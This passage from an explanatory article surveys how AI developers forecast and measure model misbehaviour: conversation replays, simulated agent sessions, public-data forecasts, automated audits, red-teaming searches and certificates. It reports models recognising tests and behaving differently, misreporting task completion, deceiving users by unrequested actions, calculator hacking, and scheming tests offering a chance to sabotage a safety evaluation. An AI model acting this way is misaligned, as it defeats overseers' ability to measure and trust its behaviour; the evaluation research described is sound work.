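To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages now came from the right period, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay method. The method seemed to cause most of the largest errors, including this one. If the replays had matched real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main problem was a difference between the replay software and the software that runs ChatGPT. It has since corrected that difference, but the published results don't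 include another release that would show whether the correction worked.

Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that replays can reveal a new problem. An automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found the habit, although the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of whether the search would find something rarer or harder to recognise.

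### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's session is harder to replay because each step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model use the real systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleting a file or sending private data to a stranger.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model had access to the original session's tool outputs and read-only access to some network services. It could also run commands on a copy of the code from that time and look up similar tool calls.

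A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the stand-in had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. The simulations therefore looked realistic to one model, GPT-5.4, but another might still notice a difference. Misbehaviour rates in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were also close to the real ones. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.5 too, but didn't report how they compared with its real behaviour.

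### Forecasts by outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, but outside testers can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators collected them by offering people free use of older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not a strong basis for choosing between two similar models.

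Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The failure rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, so the forecasts could still separate common failures from very rare ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat data at about the real rate, even though the models in the original conversations didn't do this.

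The forecasts were worst for agentic misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll put these errors at about 37 times the size of the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all kinds of misaligned behaviour, but the forecasts for these categories were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test. This is probably because WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

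Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Withholding this reasoning from the grader raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for hiding uncertainty, a category in which the grader needs to know how sure the model was.

Outsiders can also use public conversations to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to test for serious misalignment, and both methods put them in almost the same order.

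This agreement is surprising, because one method uses everyday requests and the other looks for dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may predict dangerous behaviour well, or that common, minor failures may dominate both scores. If the second explanation is right, a model could do well on Petri's overall score and still have a rare, serious flaw. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge gave nearly the same order, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

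Nobody has compared WildChat forecasts with real failure rates for models from other companies. The forecasts could be less accurate for those models, because the conversations came from people using ChatGPT.

### Tests that look like tests

Replays also make the model less likely to realise it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use can be treated as two strata with different failure rates, and traditional tests sample almost entirely from the first.

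Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts that look like tests and 2% of those that look like real use. If 99% of the prompts in a test look like tests, the measured rate will be about 0.12%. If only 5% of prompts after release look like tests, the rate will be about 1.9%, or 16 times as high. A larger test with the same mix of prompts would measure the 0.12% more precisely but would not close the gap.

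Weighting the results, as in importance sampling, could correct this if the test included enough prompts that look real. In the example, each of those prompts would need a weight of 95. If every prompt looks like a test, weighting can't help, because the tester has no information about how the model behaves on prompts that look real.

The real figures are close to this extreme. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own behaviour and say whether each came from a test or from real use:

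| Source of the record | Labelled as a test |
|---|---|
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Real conversations | 5.4% |

GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, to tell tests from real conversations. The conversations it mistook for tests often came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working. In tests of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims), GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays. Nearly all of the mentions in the scheming tests came from one of the 15 tests, which gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, and eight of the others had none.

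Newer models seem to consider more often whether they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, covers the institute's tests of models before release. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs in one test whether it was being evaluated. That figure isn't directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2, and a model can consider whether it is being evaluated without changing what it does.

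Anthropic's own analysis is more direct evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its automated safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model concluded that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured failure rates, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or might take more risks in the belief that nothing is at stake.

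Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem, at least for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat. A more capable model might still detect something odd, such as earlier replies that don't sound like its own.

### Failures neither method can forecast

Replays can't measure failures that are too rare to appear in them. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including one. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures in that time.

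Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a way to find rare failures with fewer replays. Suppose a developer knows that all failures of one kind occur in 0.1% of conversations, such as those about a particular medical emergency. If the failure rate within that group is one in 10,000, about 30,000 replays from it would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Random sampling from all conversations would require about 30 million replays for the same chance. Stratified sampling works here only if the developer knows which conversations to sample, and the researchers didn't test it in their study.

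The two forecasting methods could be combined. A developer could replay each conversation several times to estimate its failure probability, then extend a line through the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use. With such a set, the line might reveal a growing risk before any conversation in the sample fails regularly, but it would miss a separate kind of failure that left no trace in the sample.

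New uses are a harder problem, because past conversations don't contain them. If a developer gives a model access to users' bank accounts for the first time, no old conversation will show how it handles a suspicious payment. The developer could test the feature with a small group of volunteers, but they may not use it the way everyone else will. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even stratified sampling wouldn't be enough if old conversations don't lead the model to use its new abilities.

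People also change what they do in response to the model. An attacker whose request fails will try another, and if one works, thousands of people may copy it. A prompt could then go from one in 10 million messages before release to one in 10,000 within days. Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt, and in a replay the user never sees the new model's answer, so can't react to it. The OpenAI team found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several further messages, but that was an early experiment on average rates, so it gives little information about a determined attacker.

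## What does a search for the worst case prove?

A tester who searches for a failure and finds one has proved that the model can fail, but not how often it will. Finding nothing proves much less, because the model may still fail in cases the tester didn't try.

Suppose a bank's chatbot must never reveal one customer's balance to another. A single transcript is enough to show that it sometimes does. To show that it does so in one conversation in 100,000, a tester needs a random sample of conversations, or a targeted sample weighted to correct for the targeting. To show that no message of a certain kind can make it do so, the tester must test every message of that kind or find a mathematical argument that covers them all.

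| Method | Can it prove that a failure exists? | Can it measure the rate? | Can it prove that failure is impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | Yes | No | No |
| Automated search by another model | Yes | Only with suitable weights | No |
| Automated audits | Yes | Only for the scenarios they generate | No |
| Automatic discovery of weak groups | Yes | Only after a retest on new prompts | No |
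| Statistical certificates | Yes | Yes, within limits, for a stated family of prompts | No |
| Worst-case certificates | No | Upper limit only | Yes, for a stated set of inputs |

Almost any language model can in principle fail on almost any prompt, because when a model picks words at random, nearly every possible answer has some probability, however tiny. It is more useful to ask whether someone can make the model fail with a realistic amount of effort.

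Proofs of impossibility are rare partly for this reason and partly because there are so many possible prompts. If a model runs at temperature zero and its only input is 20 yes-or-no answers, a tester can try all of the roughly one million combinations. But *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens at roughly a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros.

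### Searching by hand and by machine

In human red-teaming, people try to make a model fail. They can notice a problem that nobody has defined yet, as OpenAI's testers almost did with GPT-4o, but they work slowly and tend to try what they already know. In an automated search, another model writes the prompts, reads the replies and tries again, often thousands of times. This is faster, but it finds only the failures its grader can detect.

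If a red team succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the 5% success rate describes only that team's attempts. Ordinary users might encounter the failure far less often, or more often if the team overlooked a common trigger. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* makes the same point about automated red-teaming, which shows where and how a model fails but not how likely those failures are.

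In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed early on that a search can find failures that random testing misses. They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body on its feet. A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would need over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's entire training took.

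The researchers trained a program to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting position. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the program learned from failures earlier in the agents' training, when they were worse. The search then drew many random starting positions and tested the one with the highest predicted risk. The median number of attempts needed to find a failure fell from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for the car.

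Measuring the failure rate was much harder than finding a failure. To estimate the humanoid's rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, the method needed 15,000 attempts and random testing needed 510,000, or 34 times as many. To find one failure, random testing needed about 3,100 times as many attempts as the method. The quickest way to find a failure is to keep trying the most dangerous starting position, but an accurate rate requires attempts from all the positions where the agent might fail.

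The method also helped choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen using targeted tests was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

All of this depends on the weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one. Researchers still use the same idea with language models, as with Angell and colleagues' altered copies, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) suggests trying new test scenarios on older models, which misbehave more readily. Scenarios chosen this way may miss kinds of failure that only newer models have.

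### Automated audits

Uesato and colleagues needed a simulator with a fixed range of starting positions. Language models can now invent the test situations. Anthropic has released two free tools that do this, Petri and Bloom. In both, an auditor model simulates the user and any software tools, and a judge model grades the conversation. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, and its auditor can return to an earlier point to try something else. Bloom measures how often a model shows one behaviour that the researcher has described.

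For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with two auditors, which gave 362 conversations per tested model. Three judges scored each conversation. The resulting 1,086 scores per model aren't independent, because six come from each scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misreporting it.

Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute size of a score depends on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave, "which is largely arbitrary".

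Claude models showed awareness of being tested less often when the scenarios were made more realistic, with a median drop of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Based on the transcripts, Anthropic thinks this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave came later and were easier to overlook. A model can therefore look safer in an audit because it didn't notice an opportunity to misbehave.

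Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and encouraging delusions, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. To check whether Bloom could detect known problems, they also gave Claude models hidden instructions to show ten odd habits, such as flattery. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often.

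This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong habit, but weak evidence that it would find a failure with a rare trigger. The scores also depend on the auditor. One altered model had instructions to become more and more cheerful. On a ten-point scale, its average score was about six points above the ordinary model's with other auditors, but only about one point above it with GPT-5.

Bloom's rates don't predict how often users will encounter a behaviour. The auditor keeps trying until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns, so a rate of 20% means the auditor succeeded in a fifth of its conversations. When Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, some consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently didn't.

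### Finding groups of failures

Failures are more useful to a developer if they have something in common. Automatic slice discovery looks for groups of similar inputs with high failure rates, either by clustering the test results or by training a program to predict failures from features of the inputs. The clusters of chest X-rays that exposed the problem with untreated patients are an example. Worst-group accuracy, by contrast, requires someone to define the groups first.

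Slice discovery picks groups for their bad results, so the tester needs new prompts to measure a group's failure rate. Slice discovery also can't find a group that is missing from the data.

### Certificates

A statistical certificate bounds the failure rate over a predefined family of prompts, with a stated confidence. The tester draws prompts at random from the family, counts the failures and calculates an exact binomial interval.

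Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether models gave biased answers when a prompt about a profession mentioned a man or a woman. For each of 250 partial sentences, they drew 50 random variations from a family of jailbreaks and calculated 95% limits on the share of unbiased results. The table compares the average limits with the results for one fixed jailbreak:

| Model | Unbiased with the fixed jailbreak | Certified limits for the family |
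|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |

GPT-4 looked almost perfect against the fixed jailbreak but did worse on variations of it. A developer who tested only the well-known version would have missed this.

Even when all 50 samples are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 7.1%. The limits apply to what the automatic bias detector flags, and the detector agreed with people in only 76% of cases. Chaudhary and colleagues stress that their certificates describe average behaviour over the family of prompts, not the worst prompt in it.

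Averaging certificates can also hide concentrated failures. *Lumos* (2025) certified two small models on ten prompts, with 50 random jailbreaks for each. The average lower and upper bounds on how often Qwen3-4B responded safely were 52% and 76%. But it was safe at most 21% of the time on three of the prompts, and at least 75% of the time on six others.

Certificates can give strong evidence that a model is unsafe. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) certified families of whole conversations and found that, for some families, the worst model's rate of catastrophic responses was at least 70%. *BEAVER* (2025) used 300 random prompts from a privacy test and concluded, with 95% confidence, that for each of five models at least 42% of the test's situations were risky. Raising the confidence to 99% lowered these minimums by only one or two percentage points.

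A search can also set a lower limit on the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful answer. If it finds two different harmful answers, with probabilities of one in a million and two in a million, the total probability must be at least three in a million. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explore the possible answers to a prompt, starting with those most likely to be harmful, and prove lower limits even when the true probability is extremely small. A low limit doesn't show that a prompt is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers.

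A worst-case certificate is a guarantee that covers every input in a stated set. One approach tests many randomly altered versions of a prompt, then uses a limit on how much any allowed change could affect the result. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for limited changes to harmful requests. It used a million samples for each of 50 requests and took about two weeks on eight powerful chips. The 99% confidence level applies to each request's guarantee separately, not to all 50 together.

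These guarantees don't cover larger changes or other requests, and a failed attempt to certify a model doesn't prove that the model fails. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee that limits how a model with a narrow job, such as customer support, behaves outside that job.

### Does a failure matter if users will never meet it?

Jones and colleagues argue that search can mislead developers in two ways. It can find failures that are too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss others if it covers the wrong kind of input or stops before reaching the worst ones.

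If a service receives a billion messages a day, a nonsense prompt that ordinary users would type once in 10¹⁵ messages would cause a failure about once in 2,700 years. A search could find that prompt but, because it uses only English, miss a failure that affects half of all Welsh prompts. If one message in 1,000 is in Welsh, the missed failure would happen 500,000 times a day.

The argument is much weaker when users are hostile. An attacker will type the nonsense prompt on purpose, so its rarity in ordinary use gives no protection. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that for the most serious risks even one failure can be catastrophic.

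An attacker still has to find the prompt that causes the failure. If the developer's search needed the model's weights and millions of attempts, an outsider who can only send messages may never find it. But the outsider may have a better method, so the developer shouldn't rely on the prompt staying hidden.

When nobody is trying to cause a catastrophic failure, its rate still matters. A developer with limited time should fix one that is likely to happen this year before one expected in 2,700 years. But few developers can estimate such tiny rates reliably, so proof that a catastrophic failure can happen is usually a good reason to act. Jones and colleagues suggest using both searches and forecasts, because the two methods rest on different assumptions.

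### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a failure that was there. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has a certain kind of failure, and d the chance that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

If π is 50% and d is 90%, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability to 9%. If d is only 20%, the probability is still 44%.

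Testers can estimate d by planting known failures, as Gupta and colleagues did, but the estimate will be too high if real failures are harder to find than planted ones. It can also become out of date. Uesato and colleagues tried a simple search that repeated the starting positions from which an agent had failed during training. For one humanoid agent, the search found no failures, although the agent could still fall from other positions. A developer who trains a model to refuse a red team's prompts and then retests it on the same prompts could miss remaining failures in the same way.

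The rule of three doesn't apply to a search either. A red team that tries 3,000 prompts without success can't claim a failure rate below 0.1%, because it didn't draw the prompts at random from real use.

Readers can't estimate d from the statement "We red-teamed the model extensively and found no serious problems." A more useful report would specify that ten specialists spent 40 hours each testing in English and Spanish, that an automated search made 50,000 attempts of up to 20 messages each, and that the safety filters were off. It would also include that the testers found 18 of 20 planted failures and didn't try images or other languages. Gupta and colleagues similarly advise researchers to publish Bloom's settings with its results. Another team can then repeat the search on the model's next version, but the comparison will be misleading if the developer has trained that version on the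 earlier findings.
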